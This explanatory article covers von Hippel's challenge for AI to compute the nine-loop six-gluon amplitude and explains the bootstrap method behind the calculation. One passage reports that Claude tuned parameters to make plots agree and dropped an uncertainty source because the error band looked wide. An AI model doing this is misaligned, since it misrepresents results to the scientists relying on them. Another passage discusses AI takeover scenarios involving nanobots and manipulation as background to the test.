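# Matt von Hippel's challenge to AI on scattering amplitudes and Claude's nine-loop answer

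## What are loops, and what is the six-particle amplitude?

On 7 August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to solve one of the big open problems in his old field, scattering amplitudes, with the kind of computing an academic can get. In *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), on his blog 4gravitons, he named the six-particle amplitude of N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory at nine loops as one such problem. Seven weeks later, in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), a paid guest post on the website of the AI company Anthropic, he reported that the company's model Claude had computed it.

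### Amplitudes and loops

A scattering amplitude is a formula physicists use to compute the probability that colliding particles produce a given outcome. It takes the momenta of the incoming and outgoing particles and gives a complex number, whose squared magnitude gives the probability. At the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, physicists use amplitudes to predict how often two gluons (the particles that carry the strong force) should fuse into a Higgs boson, then compare the prediction with what the detectors count.

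For realistic theories nobody knows how to write down the exact amplitude. Physicists expand it instead in powers of the coupling $g$, a number that measures how strongly the particles interact:

$$A = A^{(0)} + g^2 A^{(1)} + g^4 A^{(2)} + g^6 A^{(3)} + \dots$$

If $g$ is small, each term should change the sum by less than the one before, but the corrections can still be large. Lance Dixon, a physicist at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California whose group took the six-particle amplitude to eight loops, uses Higgs production as an example. In his slides (Dixon 2026, *AI for Theory Data*), the first term alone gives only a half or a third of the rate that physicists get once they include three corrections.

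The traditional way to compute a term is to draw Feynman diagrams, in which lines stand for particles and the points where lines meet stand for interactions. Momentum is conserved at every point, so in a diagram shaped like a tree, the momenta of the outside particles determine the momentum on every inner line. If some lines close into a ring, called a loop, extra momentum can circulate around it without changing anything outside, and quantum mechanics requires a sum over every value that momentum could take. In *Transforming the Bootstrap*, Cai, Merz and colleagues (2024) describe a loop as intermediate virtual particles whose unobserved momenta the physicist has to integrate over. The term $A^{(L)}$ collects all the diagrams with $L$ loops, so "nine loops" means the ninth correction to the simplest estimate.

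Each loop makes the integrals harder by adding four variables to integrate over, one for each component of a momentum (one of energy, three of direction). At nine loops there are 36. The number of diagrams also rises. Attaching a new line to a diagram at two places adds a loop, and bigger diagrams have more places to attach one. The number of diagrams is therefore multiplied by a larger factor with each loop, which is called factorial growth. Exponential growth, where the factor stays the same, is slower, but the increase is still large after nine steps. Von Hippel wrote on 4gravitons that these calculations typically scale "exponentially or even factorially" with the number of loops.

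Calculations for the real strong force therefore stop after a few loops. Dixon puts the frontier at three loops when two particles scatter into two and one of the four has a mass, and at two loops when two massless particles scatter into four, making six in all.

### N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory and the planar limit

Quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, contains gluons and quarks. It is one of the Yang-Mills theories, in which the force carriers interact with one another. N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory keeps the gluons but replaces the quarks with four gluinos, which are matter-like partners of the gluon, and six scalars, which have no spin. All of these particles are massless. Supersymmetry, a symmetry between particles of different spin, turns them into one another. "N=4" means that the theory has four copies of this symmetry, whereas QCD has none.

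So much symmetry simplifies the calculations. A single formula can cover gluons, gluinos and scalars because they are in effect different forms of one particle. The coupling has the same value at every energy, whereas in QCD it changes with energy. The answers are also more uniform: at each loop order, the simplest N=4 amplitudes contain functions of only one degree of complexity, while a QCD amplitude mixes functions of several degrees and multiplies them by complicated fractions involving the momenta.

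Physicists usually simplify the theory further by taking the planar limit. Gluons carry a charge called colour, which comes in three kinds in QCD. In the planar limit, the number of colours $N_c$ goes to infinity while the product $N_c g^2$ stays fixed. The only diagrams that matter then are those that can be drawn on a flat sheet without lines crossing. There are far fewer of these, and their number grows exponentially with the number of loops, while the total number of diagrams grows factorially.

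In most quantum field theories, adding terms to the expansion in the coupling eventually makes the estimate worse. Dixon and Li (2026), in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*, give reasons to expect that the planar N=4 series converges instead, as long as $N_c g^2/(4\pi)^2$ stays below 1/16. If it does, the series adds up to a definite function, and each new loop order is evidence about that function. This helps explain why physicists want nine loops of a theory that does not describe nature. Pagès (2026), in *AI for amplitudes*, calls a formula valid at all loop orders one of the holy grails of the field.

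No experiment can test the nine-loop result, though, because the theory doesn't describe the real world. Nature has quarks and three colours, and nobody has ever seen a gluino or a massless scalar. Physicists use the theory to try out methods and look for patterns, and they sometimes compare it to the hydrogen atom, the simple system on which an earlier generation learned quantum mechanics.

The N=4 theory does have some connection to QCD. For the collision of two gluons into a Higgs boson and a gluon, Dixon and Li report that the most complicated part of the QCD answer matches the corresponding N=4 answer through three loops (at three loops the comparison is for large $N_c$). They also caution that the connection is not always precise, and the simpler parts of the QCD answer still have to be calculated another way. For six gluons, QCD results are far behind those in the N=4 theory. *Bootstrapping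 two-loop six-gluon amplitudes in QCD* (2026) determines only the most complicated part of one planar type of two-loop amplitude.

### Why six particles

In planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory, physicists know the amplitudes for four and five particles at every loop order. They follow from a formula called the BDS ansatz, after Zvi Bern, Lance Dixon and Vladimir Smirnov, which roughly puts the one-loop answer in an exponential. The formula also accounts for the infinities that arise whenever massless particles can emit others of vanishingly small energy. For six particles, it gives only part of the answer.

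The reason is a hidden symmetry called dual conformal symmetry. The particles' momenta add up to zero, so when laid end to end they form a closed polygon with corners $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, one for each particle. The squared distance between corners $i$ and $j$ is written $x_{ij}^2$. Because the particles are massless, the distance between neighbouring corners is zero, and only the distances between non-neighbours can vary. The symmetry can stretch the distances at each corner by a separate factor, so any part of the amplitude that respects the symmetry can depend only on ratios of distances in which all those factors cancel.

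Four corners have just two non-neighbouring distances, $x_{13}^2$ and $x_{24}^2$, which share no corner, so nothing can cancel. Five corners have five distances and five factors to get rid of, and the only combination that works is a plain constant. With nothing left to depend on, the symmetry settles the four- and five-particle amplitudes. Six corners have nine distances and six factors, which leaves three independent ratios, $u$, $v$ and $w$. The first is

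$$u = \frac{x_{46}^2 \, x_{13}^2}{x_{36}^2 \, x_{14}^2}$$

Corners 1, 3, 4 and 6 each appear once above the line and once below. Adding one to every corner number, with 6 going back to 1, turns $u$ into $v$, and doing it again turns $v$ into $w$. The symmetry allows any function of $u$, $v$ and $w$ to multiply the BDS formula. Six particles is the first hard case because someone has to compute that function loop by loop.

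The amplitude also depends on helicity, which is plus if a particle spins along its direction of motion and minus if it spins against it. Physicists count all six particles as outgoing. If all six gluons have the same helicity, or all but one do, the amplitude is zero. The case with two minus and four plus is called maximally helicity-violating (MHV), and the case with three of each is called next-to-maximally helicity-violating (NMHV). The case with four minus and two plus is the mirror image of MHV, so it follows from it. Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues (2019), von Hippel among them, took the calculation to six and seven loops in *Six-Gluon Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory…*, and they point out that the MHV and NMHV cases therefore contain the entire six-particle amplitude.

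MHV is the easier of the two. It needs one unknown function of $u$, $v$ and $w$, called the remainder function, while NMHV needs additional functions, each multiplied by its own momentum-dependent factor. *我国科学家借助新方法与AI，突破最大超对称杨–米尔斯理论高圈计算难关* (韩, 2026), a journalist's article on a Chinese group that had worked on both types, notes that Claude's nine-loop answer is for MHV.

### Weight, symbol and the number of words

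The functions that appear in these amplitudes are polylogarithms, which generalise the ordinary logarithm. The simplest new one is the dilogarithm:

$$\mathrm{Li}_2(x) = \int_0^x \frac{dt}{t} \int_0^t \frac{dt'}{1-t'}$$

It has two integrals, one inside the other. The number of nested integrals is the function's weight, so a logarithm has weight 1 and a dilogarithm weight 2. In planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory the six-particle amplitude at $L$ loops has weight $2L$ throughout. At one loop the finite part of the MHV amplitude that respects the symmetry fits on a line, as Caron-Huot and colleagues write it:

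$$\mathrm{Li}_2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{u}\right) + \mathrm{Li}_2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{v}\right) + \mathrm{Li}_2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{w}\right)$$

Nobody writes out the later ones this way, because the number of functions required grows about fivefold with each step in weight, and each loop adds two steps. *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality* (Dixon and Liu, 2023) estimates that the seven-loop answer might take around a billion terms.

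They work with the symbol instead, an encoding of a function as a sum of words spelled in a small alphabet. To find it, differentiate the function again and again and write down what comes off each time. Dixon compares the procedure to DNA sequencing, where a chemical reaction cuts one letter at a time from the end of a strand. For the dilogarithm, the first derivative is

$$d\,\mathrm{Li}_2(x) = -\ln(1-x)\; d\ln x$$

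The factor $d\ln x$ says that the last letter is $x$. What remains is $-\ln(1-x)$, whose derivative is $-d\ln(1-x)$, so the letter before it is $1-x$, with coefficient $-1$. Nothing is left to differentiate. The symbol is a single two-letter word,

$$\mathcal{S}[\mathrm{Li}_2(x)] = -\,(1-x)\otimes x$$

where the sign $\otimes$ just keeps the letters apart and in order.

Letters behave like the arguments of logarithms. A product in one position splits the word into a sum of two words, a reciprocal flips the word's sign, and an overall minus sign inside a letter drops out. Putting $x = 1 - 1/u$ into the formula therefore gives $u\otimes(1-u) - u\otimes u$. $v$ and $w$ give terms of the same form, so the one-loop expression above has six words, each with coefficient 1 or $-1$.

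The symbol loses constants. The derivative of a number such as $\pi^2$ is zero, so a term made of $\pi^2$ times a simpler function does not appear in the symbol. A physicist can read most of the answer's structure from the symbol but needs extra information to recover the full function. At nine loops, the Chinese group obtained symbols, while Claude, according to 韩, produced the function.

The six-particle alphabet has nine letters:

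$$u,\quad v,\quad w,\quad 1-u,\quad 1-v,\quad 1-w,\quad y_u,\quad y_v,\quad y_w$$

The last three letters are more complicated combinations of $u$, $v$ and $w$ that involve a square root, and each turns into its reciprocal when the collision is reflected in a mirror. Weight $2L$ means that each word has $2L$ letters, so every word at nine loops has 18. There are $9^{18}$ possible words of that length, or about $1.5 \times 10^{17}$. Storing one eight-byte coefficient for each would take more than a million one-terabyte drives.

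Nearly all of those coefficients are zero because physical and mathematical conditions rule out most words. The conditions also relate the remaining coefficients to each other. The three-particle form factor, a close relative of the amplitude in which a local operator produces the particles, gives an idea of how many words remain. Its alphabet has only six letters. Cai and colleagues list the number of words in its symbol up to eight loops, Pagès estimates the number for nine loops, and 韩 gives the Chinese group's count for ten.

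| Loops | Letters per word | Possible words, six-particle amplitude (9 letters) | Possible words, form factor (6 letters) | Words that occur in the form factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 81 | 36 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6,561 | 1,296 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 531,441 | 46,656 | 636 |
| 4 | 8 | 43 million | 1.7 million | 11,208 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.5 billion | 60 million | 263,880 |
| 6 | 12 | 2.8 × 10^11 | 2.2 billion | 4.9 million |
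| 7 | 14 | 2.3 × 10^13 | 7.8 × 10^10 | 93 million |
| 8 | 16 | 1.9 × 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 1.7 billion |
| 9 | 18 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 1.0 × 10^14 | about 30 billion |
| 10 | 20 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 3.7 × 10^15 | about 539 billion |

At nine loops, only about three in ten thousand of the form factor's possible words occur. But from five loops on, each further loop multiplies the number of words that do occur by roughly 18. Physicists can compress the symbol so that they never handle all of these words one by one. Cai and colleagues found that even with this compression, the number of unknown coefficients and the number of equations that fix them each grow about fourfold per loop, so each loop takes at least 16 times as much computation as the one before.

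## What did von Hippel ask AI to do, and why?

Von Hippel knew this growth from his own research. He co-authored the papers that calculated the six-particle amplitude at five loops in 2016 and at six and seven loops in 2019, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) noted in *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题*. He has since left research and worked freelance, and he posts on his blog every week.

### A benchmark from Lancefest

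The idea for the challenge came from Lancefest, a birthday conference for Lance Dixon that his colleagues and former students attended at the University of Edinburgh from 24 to 26 June 2026. The Higgs Centre for Theoretical Physics, in *Lancefest Workshop*, lists von Hippel as one of four organisers and Anastasia Volovich, a physicist at Brown University, as one of the speakers. In her talk, Volovich proposed nine loops as the yardstick "against which any 'AI takeover' should be measured". Von Hippel quoted the line in *It Got to My Field* (2026), a blog post he published on the same day as the guest post, and wrote that his challenge grew out of discussions at Lancefest and her talk in particular.

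Volovich may only have meant AI taking over the work of amplitudes researchers. Still, the origin matters for how much the test is worth. Nine loops was a target that people in the field had picked for themselves, and not one that an AI company went looking for because its model could manage it. (Anthropic did get to choose which of von Hippel's problems to attempt.)

In the guest post, von Hippel explains that well-informed people had given him opposite forecasts about AI, some expecting superintelligence within a few years and others expecting progress to stall. He isn't an AI expert and didn't feel able to judge between them, so he wanted to see a language model make progress on something he knew was difficult because he had tried something similar. He recalled some of that experience in a post from Lancefest on 4gravitons. His PhD adviser had gone on sabbatical and sent him to work with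 Dixon, who worked much faster using a laptop and the algebra program Maple, while von Hippel ran a rival program, Mathematica, overnight on a cluster of twenty machines.

### The challenge

Von Hippel later wrote that the title of the August post, *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*, was a joke, "the content less so".

Von Hippel observed in his post that scholars tend to be sceptical of AI until it reaches their own field. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, Go players could still believe that their game was too complex for a machine, until AlphaGo won at Go as well. AlphaFold then overtook human experts at predicting how proteins fold, but it had learned from a huge collection of carefully labelled protein structures, so scientists in fields without such data could still expect to be safe. Now language models can search the scientific literature and loosely imitate the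 reasoning in a mathematical proof. Von Hippel knew that he might be about to make the same mistake as other scholars, but he thought scattering amplitudes was special and was willing to take the risk.

He named four achievements that would count as "something meaningful":

- determining whether N=8 supergravity, the most symmetric quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions, gives infinite answers at seven loops;
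- finding the six-particle amplitude of N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory at nine loops;
- getting one loop past the state of the art in gravitational-wave physics, which stood at around four loops according to his conference report *Amplitudes 2026* (2026);
- getting one loop past the state of the art in collider physics.

At the end of the post he repeated only the supergravity and nine-loop problems. He didn't number his conditions, but there are three of them:

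1. The AI has to solve one of the field's big outstanding problems. "Student-level results" don't count.
2. It has to do this with the kind of computing resources an academic can get.
3. The solution has to show that a computational limit which everyone expected to be an obstacle doesn't actually matter.

Von Hippel didn't say how much computing an academic has, or whether the computing used to run the AI model should count. His other posts on 4gravitons give only a rough sense of scale. Twenty machines running overnight comes to a couple of hundred machine-hours, while in July 2026 he cited a calculation of 100,000 processor-hours as an example of physicists using "genuine supercomputers". An academic's share presumably lies between these.

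His August wording also set no limit on human help, so a physicist could apparently have worked alongside the AI. In September he explained that AI companies had usually talked to an academic before attempting a problem, and that he had expected them to do so again.

### What counted as student-level

Von Hippel didn't list the "student-level" results he had in mind, but one of them almost certainly came from *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, February 2026). The paper studied tree-level amplitudes, meaning those without loops, in which one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus. Physicists normally take these amplitudes to be zero.

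Each gluon has a polarisation vector, which describes its spin. The amplitude is a single number, so every polarisation vector has to combine with another vector, either a second polarisation or a momentum. Physicists have some freedom in how they write the polarisation vectors, and with only one minus gluon, they can choose them so that any two combine to give zero. Each of the $n$ polarisation vectors then has to combine with a momentum. But a tree diagram with $n$ gluons supplies at most $n-2$ momenta, so some polarisation vectors have nothing to combine with and the amplitude is zero.

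Guevara and colleagues exploited a gap in this argument. For two massless particles $i$ and $j$, the squared total momentum splits into two factors:

$$(p_i + p_j)^2 = \langle ij \rangle\,[ij]$$

The convenient choice of polarisation vectors involves dividing by $\langle 1a \rangle$, where gluon 1 is the minus gluon and $a is any of the others, so it isn't available when that factor is zero. In ordinary spacetime, $\langle ij \rangle$ and $[ij]$ can only be zero together. They can be zero separately if the momenta are complex, or in Klein space, which has two dimensions of time and two of space. The physicists found that single-minus amplitudes can be nonzero when every $\langle ij \rangle$ is zero and the $[ij]$ are not, a situation they call half-collinear.

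The human authors worked out the formulas for three to six gluons, which quickly became messy. The six-gluon formula has 32 terms. The OpenAI model GPT-5.2 Pro found that the formulas become much simpler in a special region, where one minus gluon comes in and all the plus gluons go out. It used the simplified cases to guess a formula for any number of gluons, and the value of this formula is always 1, −1 or 0. An unreleased OpenAI model proved the formula. The authors checked it by hand with a recursion that builds amplitudes with many gluons from amplitudes with fewer. They also checked that the formula behaves correctly when one gluon's energy goes to zero.

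A follow-up in March, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity. The old rule still holds outside these special configurations. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derives it again for more than three particles and mentions the half-collinear case as an exception.

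Von Hippel assessed the gluon paper in *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like*, a post of 13 March 2026. He had helped mentor one of the paper's authors, Alfredo Guevara, during Guevara's master's degree. He thought the AI had done about what students do on amplitudes papers. Senior researchers notice something odd and calculate a few messy examples, and later a student looking for a project tidies the examples and generalises them.

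Von Hippel thought most students could simplify the examples with Mathematica, perhaps after a couple of weeks of struggling, and that guessing the general formula from the simplified cases was easy. The proof interested him more because it started from time-ordered perturbation theory, an old-fashioned technique that none of the authors was known for using. A student who came up with that would have shown initiative, since they'd have had to learn it from someone other than their supervisor. He found the same step less impressive from a language model, though possibly quite useful, because a language model is trained on papers from the whole field.

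Von Hippel understood from the available descriptions that the unreleased model had run for twelve hours without further input and had both guessed and proved the formula. He compared this to several months of work by "an unusually bright student", so the label "student-level" was not entirely dismissive.

Von Hippel's main complaint was that OpenAI and the physicists had published neither the prompts nor the output for the gluon result, so he couldn't tell how much the humans had contributed. He wanted to know what the prompt was, whether the model had succeeded on its first try, what the run had cost, whether anyone would use the formula, and how easily another expert could have found it. In the comments, Vasily Sotnikov raised a different objection. He thought the formula deserved publication, but that nonzero amplitudes at complex momenta should hardly surprise specialists, because the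 three-particle amplitude exists for essentially the same reason. Von Hippel replied that few people had probably thought it through.

Another result that fits the description came from Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard. In *Vibe physics*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, Schwartz (2026) described supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in collider physics. When electrons and positrons collide, a number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the resulting spray of particles. The standard approximation breaks down at a kink in the C-parameter's distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and the task was to correct the approximation there. Schwartz deliberately chose a project suited to a second-year graduate student, one he was confident he could do himself.

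He first asked several leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then split the work into 102 tasks and guided Claude through them using only text instructions. The project took two weeks, 110 drafts and 50 to 60 hours of his own time. He estimated that he would have needed three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a student.

Claude was fast, but Schwartz could not trust it. It adjusted parameters to make plots agree, and it dropped one source of uncertainty from a graph because the error band looked too wide. The paper's central formula was also wrong at first, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz took hours to confirm where the problem was, and Claude fixed the formula once he told it which part to derive again. This is why a physicist in August 2026 might have doubted that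 an AI could reliably complete a long calculation without an expert checking every step.

In *Amplitudes 2026*, von Hippel also mentioned a more recent example. Zihan Zhou and Nima Arkani-Hamed had found a general formula for a geometric object connected with water waves, with help from Claude.

Von Hippel was asking for a different kind of achievement from these projects, none of which was limited by computing power. Schwartz's simulations took about 40 processor-hours, and the hard part of the gluon paper was spotting a pattern and proving it.

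### Why computing power and not new ideas

Von Hippel thought originality was the wrong measure of AI's limits, though people who argue about those limits often ask whether it can have new ideas. In a March 2026 post on 4gravitons, he had argued that human creativity mostly recombines existing ideas and filters them through experience, and that nothing about this makes it impossible to mechanise. He suspected that if language models are bad at originality, it is because scientists publish the polished argument and rarely write down how they came to the idea, including the wrong turns.

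In August, von Hippel wrote that what matters is what the ideas accomplish, and he connected this to how frightened people should be of AI. In some of the worst scenarios, an AI uses computer models of molecules to design self-replicating nanobots, or simulates people's minds to manipulate them irresistibly. Critics have replied that such simulations would take more computing power than anyone could build. If the critics are right, an AI could do these things only by finding a method that needs less computing power. It therefore makes sense to look for signs that AI can get around computational limits, and amplitudes research has problems where experts already believe they know of such a limit. An AI that solved one of them on an academic's budget would have done something that seemed to need far more computing power than it had.

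In the guest post, von Hippel adds the practical point that nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it, whereas computation seemed more solid to him. When an AI finds a clever proof, sceptics can always suggest afterwards that the idea was easy to find and nobody had looked. A result that beats a cost estimate made in advance is harder to explain away.

Von Hippel had also seen a simple idea save a lot of computing. To calculate Feynman diagrams, physicists solve long lists of equations that relate thousands or even millions of integrals to a much smaller set. For about 25 years they chose those equations with a rule of thumb from the physicist Stefano Laporta. Then Johann Usovitsch added a single condition to the rule and cut the number of equations by a factor of twenty. Von Hippel and Matthias Wilhelm looked for further improvements with FunSearch, a method in which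 a language model proposes new programs and the best ones go on to the next round. He wrote on 4gravitons that the search rediscovered Usovitsch's rule after a few days and then found a slightly better one. A simpler method without a language model later found good rules within hours. He didn't think the result was useful yet, but the episode shows that the amount of computing a calculation needs can look fixed for decades just because nobody has tried the right small change.

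The weakest step in the argument is from amplitudes to nanobots. Planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory is highly symmetric, and physicists use that symmetry to find shortcuts. Large molecules and human minds may offer nothing comparable, in which case a shortcut for amplitudes would be poor evidence of shortcuts for simulating them. The scenarios might also need less computing than the critics assume. Human con artists don't simulate their victims' brains, and a manipulative AI might not have to either. An AI could therefore fail von Hippel's test and still be dangerous. If it passed, that would weaken the specific reassurance that some feared ability is out of reach because it would take too much computing.

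### Known methods and a limit to get around

Von Hippel wrote on 4gravitons that physicists could in principle solve any of the problems he named "with no new ideas, just using known methods", if they had a lot more computing power. This makes the problems a test of computing rather than inspiration, but it also means that an AI could reach nine loops in ways that have very different implications.

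If a company ran the known methods on an enormous cluster, it would get the answer but fail the second condition, and nobody would learn much about AI. If an AI instead invented a method that needed far less computing, it would meet all three conditions. The argument about nanobots concerns this second outcome.

The known methods might also turn out to have been feasible all along, because physicists had overestimated the computing power required or because nobody had yet written efficient enough code. Taken literally, the third condition would still hold, since a limit that everyone expected to matter would have turned out not to. But the AI would have shown that the calculation needed less computing power than people thought, rather than finding a way around a real limit. That is much weaker evidence that AI could do things that really do need more computers than anyone can build.

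Von Hippel wrote in *It Got to My Field* that he had thought the nine-loop problem would need "a novel technique" to avoid the computing otherwise required. But the challenge as he worded it in August doesn't require a new technique, so what a success would show depends on what the known methods are and how much computing they need at nine loops.

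## How can an amplitude be computed without Feynman diagrams?

The known method for the six-particle amplitude is the bootstrap. Physicists write down every function that could be the answer, then use known properties of the amplitude to rule out all but one. Von Hippel described it on 4gravitons as "a clear recipe, honed and explained over multiple papers", though not an easy one. Claude used the same method in two independent ways, according to a newspaper report by 张 (2026), *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*.

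Nobody has to integrate over loop momenta in a bootstrap. Dixon writes the starting point as

$$A = \sum_m c_m F_m$$

where the $F_m$ are known functions and the $c_m$ are unknown rational numbers. This sum is called the ansatz. Each property of the amplitude gives linear equations for the $c_m$, which turns a problem about integrals into one about linear algebra. The steps are:

1. Choose the alphabet of letters that can occur in the symbol.
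2. Build all the allowed functions of weight 1, then weight 2, and so on up to weight $2L$.
3. Write the ansatz as a sum of all the weight-$2L$ functions, each with an unknown coefficient.
4. Impose the amplitude's symmetries and the other conditions that hold for any momenta.
5. Compare the ansatz with independent results for special momenta until no unknowns are left.

The nine-letter alphabet is an assumption. Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues (2020), in *The Steinmann Cluster Bootstrap for N=4 Super Yang-Mills Amplitudes*, trace the letters to an explicit two-loop calculation. Cluster algebras also give a mathematical reason to expect them. A cluster algebra is a set of variables generated from a few starting ones by a fixed exchange rule. For six-particle momenta, the rule produces exactly nine variables before repeating, and they match the nine letters. This doesn't prove that no other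 letter appears at higher loops, but if one did, the equations would probably have no solution at some point.

### The two ends of a word

Most of the conditions restrict which letters can come first, last or next to each other in a word. Derivatives act on the last letter, while the first letter is related to discontinuities. These occur because a function like $\ln u$ has more than one value. If $u$ travels once around zero in the complex plane, $\ln u$ gains an extra $2\pi i$, and physicists call this change a discontinuity. To find the symbol of the discontinuity around a letter, they take the words that start with that letter, remove it, and multiply by $2\pi i$. For example, the symbol of the dilogarithm $\mathrm{Li}_2(x)$ is $-(1-x)\otimes x$, so taking $x$ around 1 changes the function by $-2\pi i \ln x$.

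The *first-entry condition* requires every word to start with $u$, $v$ or $w$, so the only functions at weight 1 are $\ln u$, $\ln v$ and $\ln w$. It holds because an amplitude's discontinuities start only where intermediate particles can become real instead of virtual. With massless particles in the planar limit, this happens where the squared total momentum of some neighbouring outside particles passes through zero. These squared momenta are the distances $x_{ij}^2$ that make up the ratios $u$, $v$ and $w$, so these ratios become zero or infinite at the right places, while the other six letters don't.

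*Integrability* is the requirement that a combination of words comes from an actual function. Differentiating a function by $u$ and then by $v$ has to give the same result as differentiating by $v$ and then by $u$. Take the single word $u\otimes v$. It would belong to a function with

$$dF = \ln u \; d\ln v$$

The derivative of this $F$ with respect to $u$ is zero, so differentiating by $u$ and then by $v$ gives zero. Differentiating by $v$ first gives $(\ln u)/v$, and then differentiating by $u$ gives $1/(uv)$. The two results differ, so no such function exists. Adding the word $v\otimes u$ fixes this, because $\ln u\,d\ln v + \ln v\,d\ln u$ is the derivative of $\ln u \ln v$.

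### Weight 2 by hand

At weight 2 there are three choices for the first letter and nine for the second, which gives 27 words. They fall into five groups:

| Words | Number of words | Integrable combinations |
|---|---|---|
| $u\otimes u$ and similar | 3 | 3 |
| $u\otimes(1-u)$ and similar | 3 | 3 |
| $u\otimes v$ and similar | 6 | 3 |
| $u\otimes(1-v)$ and similar | 6 | 0 |
| $u\otimes y_u$, $u\otimes y_v$ and similar | 9 | 0 |

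Words in the first two rows depend on only one variable, so there is no second order of differentiation to compare. In the third row, the words have to pair up as $u\otimes v + v\otimes u$. The difference $u\otimes v - v\otimes u$ has a mismatch proportional to $1/(uv)$, while $u\otimes(1-v)$ and $v\otimes(1-u)$ have mismatches proportional to $1/(u(1-v))$ and $1/(v(1-u))$, so no combination of the three cancels. Words with a $y$ letter have mismatches containing a square root, which can't cancel against the others or among themselves. The first function that needs a $y$ letter appears at weight 3.

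That leaves nine functions, the same number that Caron-Huot and colleagues found. Six are the products of two logarithms, such as $\ln^2 u$ and $\ln u\ln v$, and the other three are the dilogarithms $\mathrm{Li}_2(1-1/u)$, $\mathrm{Li}_2(1-1/v)$ and $\mathrm{Li}_2(1-1/w)$.

The *Steinmann relations* remove three of them. If particles 2, 3 and 4 come from a real intermediate state, physicists can draw a cut through the diagram that separates them from 5, 6 and 1. A cut that separates 3, 4 and 5 from 6, 1 and 2 would cross it. The physicist Othmar Steinmann found that an amplitude can't have a discontinuity from one cut followed by a discontinuity from another that crosses it. This holds in any quantum field theory. Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues (2016), in *Bootstrapping a Five-Loop Amplitude Using Steinmann Relations*, applied the relations to groups of three particles. They left out pairs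 because the squared momentum of a pair of massless particles generally can't change sign without other squared momenta changing sign too, so it is unclear what the relations would imply for pairs.

Six particles in order have three such groups: 123, 234 and 345. (The other three are the same cuts seen from the other side.) It helps to replace $u$, $v$ and $w$ with the letters

$$a = \frac{u}{vw}, \qquad b = \frac{v}{wu}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{uv}$$

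because each of these contains the squared momentum of only one group. For $a$ it is 234, for $b$ it is 345, and for $c$ it is 123. Any two of the groups overlap without one containing the other, so their cuts cross. The Steinmann relations therefore forbid a word from starting with two different letters out of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

In the new letters, the six products of logarithms become $\ln^2 a$, $\ln^2 b$, $\ln^2 c$, $\ln a\ln b$, $\ln b\ln c$ and $\ln c\ln a$. The symbol of $\ln a \ln b$ is $a\otimes b + b\otimes a$, which breaks the rule, and so do the symbols of the other two mixed products. The dilogarithms are fine. For instance, $\mathrm{Li}_2(1-1/u)$ has the symbol $u \otimes \frac{1-u}{u}$, and since $u = 1/\sqrt{bc}$, this equals

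$$-\tfrac12\, b\otimes \tfrac{1-u}{u} \;-\; \tfrac12\, c\otimes\tfrac{1-u}{u}$$

Neither word has two of the letters $a$, $b$ and $c$ next to each other. The six remaining functions are three squared logarithms and three dilogarithms. Caron-Huot and colleagues list the same six.

### Building higher weights

To get from one weight to the next, physicists attach each of the nine letters to the end of every function they already have, then keep the integrable combinations. The first letters don't change, so the first-entry condition and the original Steinmann relations carry over automatically.

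In the amplitudes they had already computed, physicists noticed that the ban on mixing $a$, $b$ and $c$ holds for every pair of neighbouring letters in a word, not just the first pair. This broader ban is called the *extended Steinmann relations*. Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *The Cosmic Galois Group and Extended Steinmann Relations*, give a physical argument for it. An amplitude has many values, depending on how the momenta have travelled around its singular points, and the Steinmann relations should hold for all of them. Travelling around a singular point adds discontinuities, and each discontinuity removes a letter from the front of a word, so any neighbouring pair can become the first pair. The argument isn't a proof, and the physicists conjecture that the extended relations hold at all orders, as they have in every amplitude the physicists computed.

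Caron-Huot and colleagues counted the independent symbols at each weight with and without these conditions. The dashes stand for sizes they didn't know:

| Weight | Loops | First entry and integrability | With Steinmann | With extended Steinmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 75 | 29 | 26 |
| 6 | 3 | 643 | 134 | 98 |
| 8 | 4 | 5,897 | 562 | 340 |
| 10 | 5 | — | 2,192 | 1,085 |
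| 12 | 6 | — | 8,240 | 3,224 |

There are about 280 billion possible twelve-letter words, but only 3,224 combinations of them are candidates for a six-loop amplitude.

To fit the amplitude into this smaller space, the physicists remove its infinities by dividing it by the BDS-like ansatz, a modified version of the BDS formula that contains no three-particle momenta. Dividing by the original BDS formula would also remove the infinities, but its exponential involves products of functions, and a product of functions that satisfy the Steinmann relations may not satisfy them itself. For example, $\ln a$ and $\ln b$ each satisfy them, but $\ln a\ln b$ doesn't.

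Constants need separate treatment because the symbol drops them. The relevant ones are mostly zeta values, such as

$$\zeta_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2^n} + \frac{1}{3^n} + \dots$$

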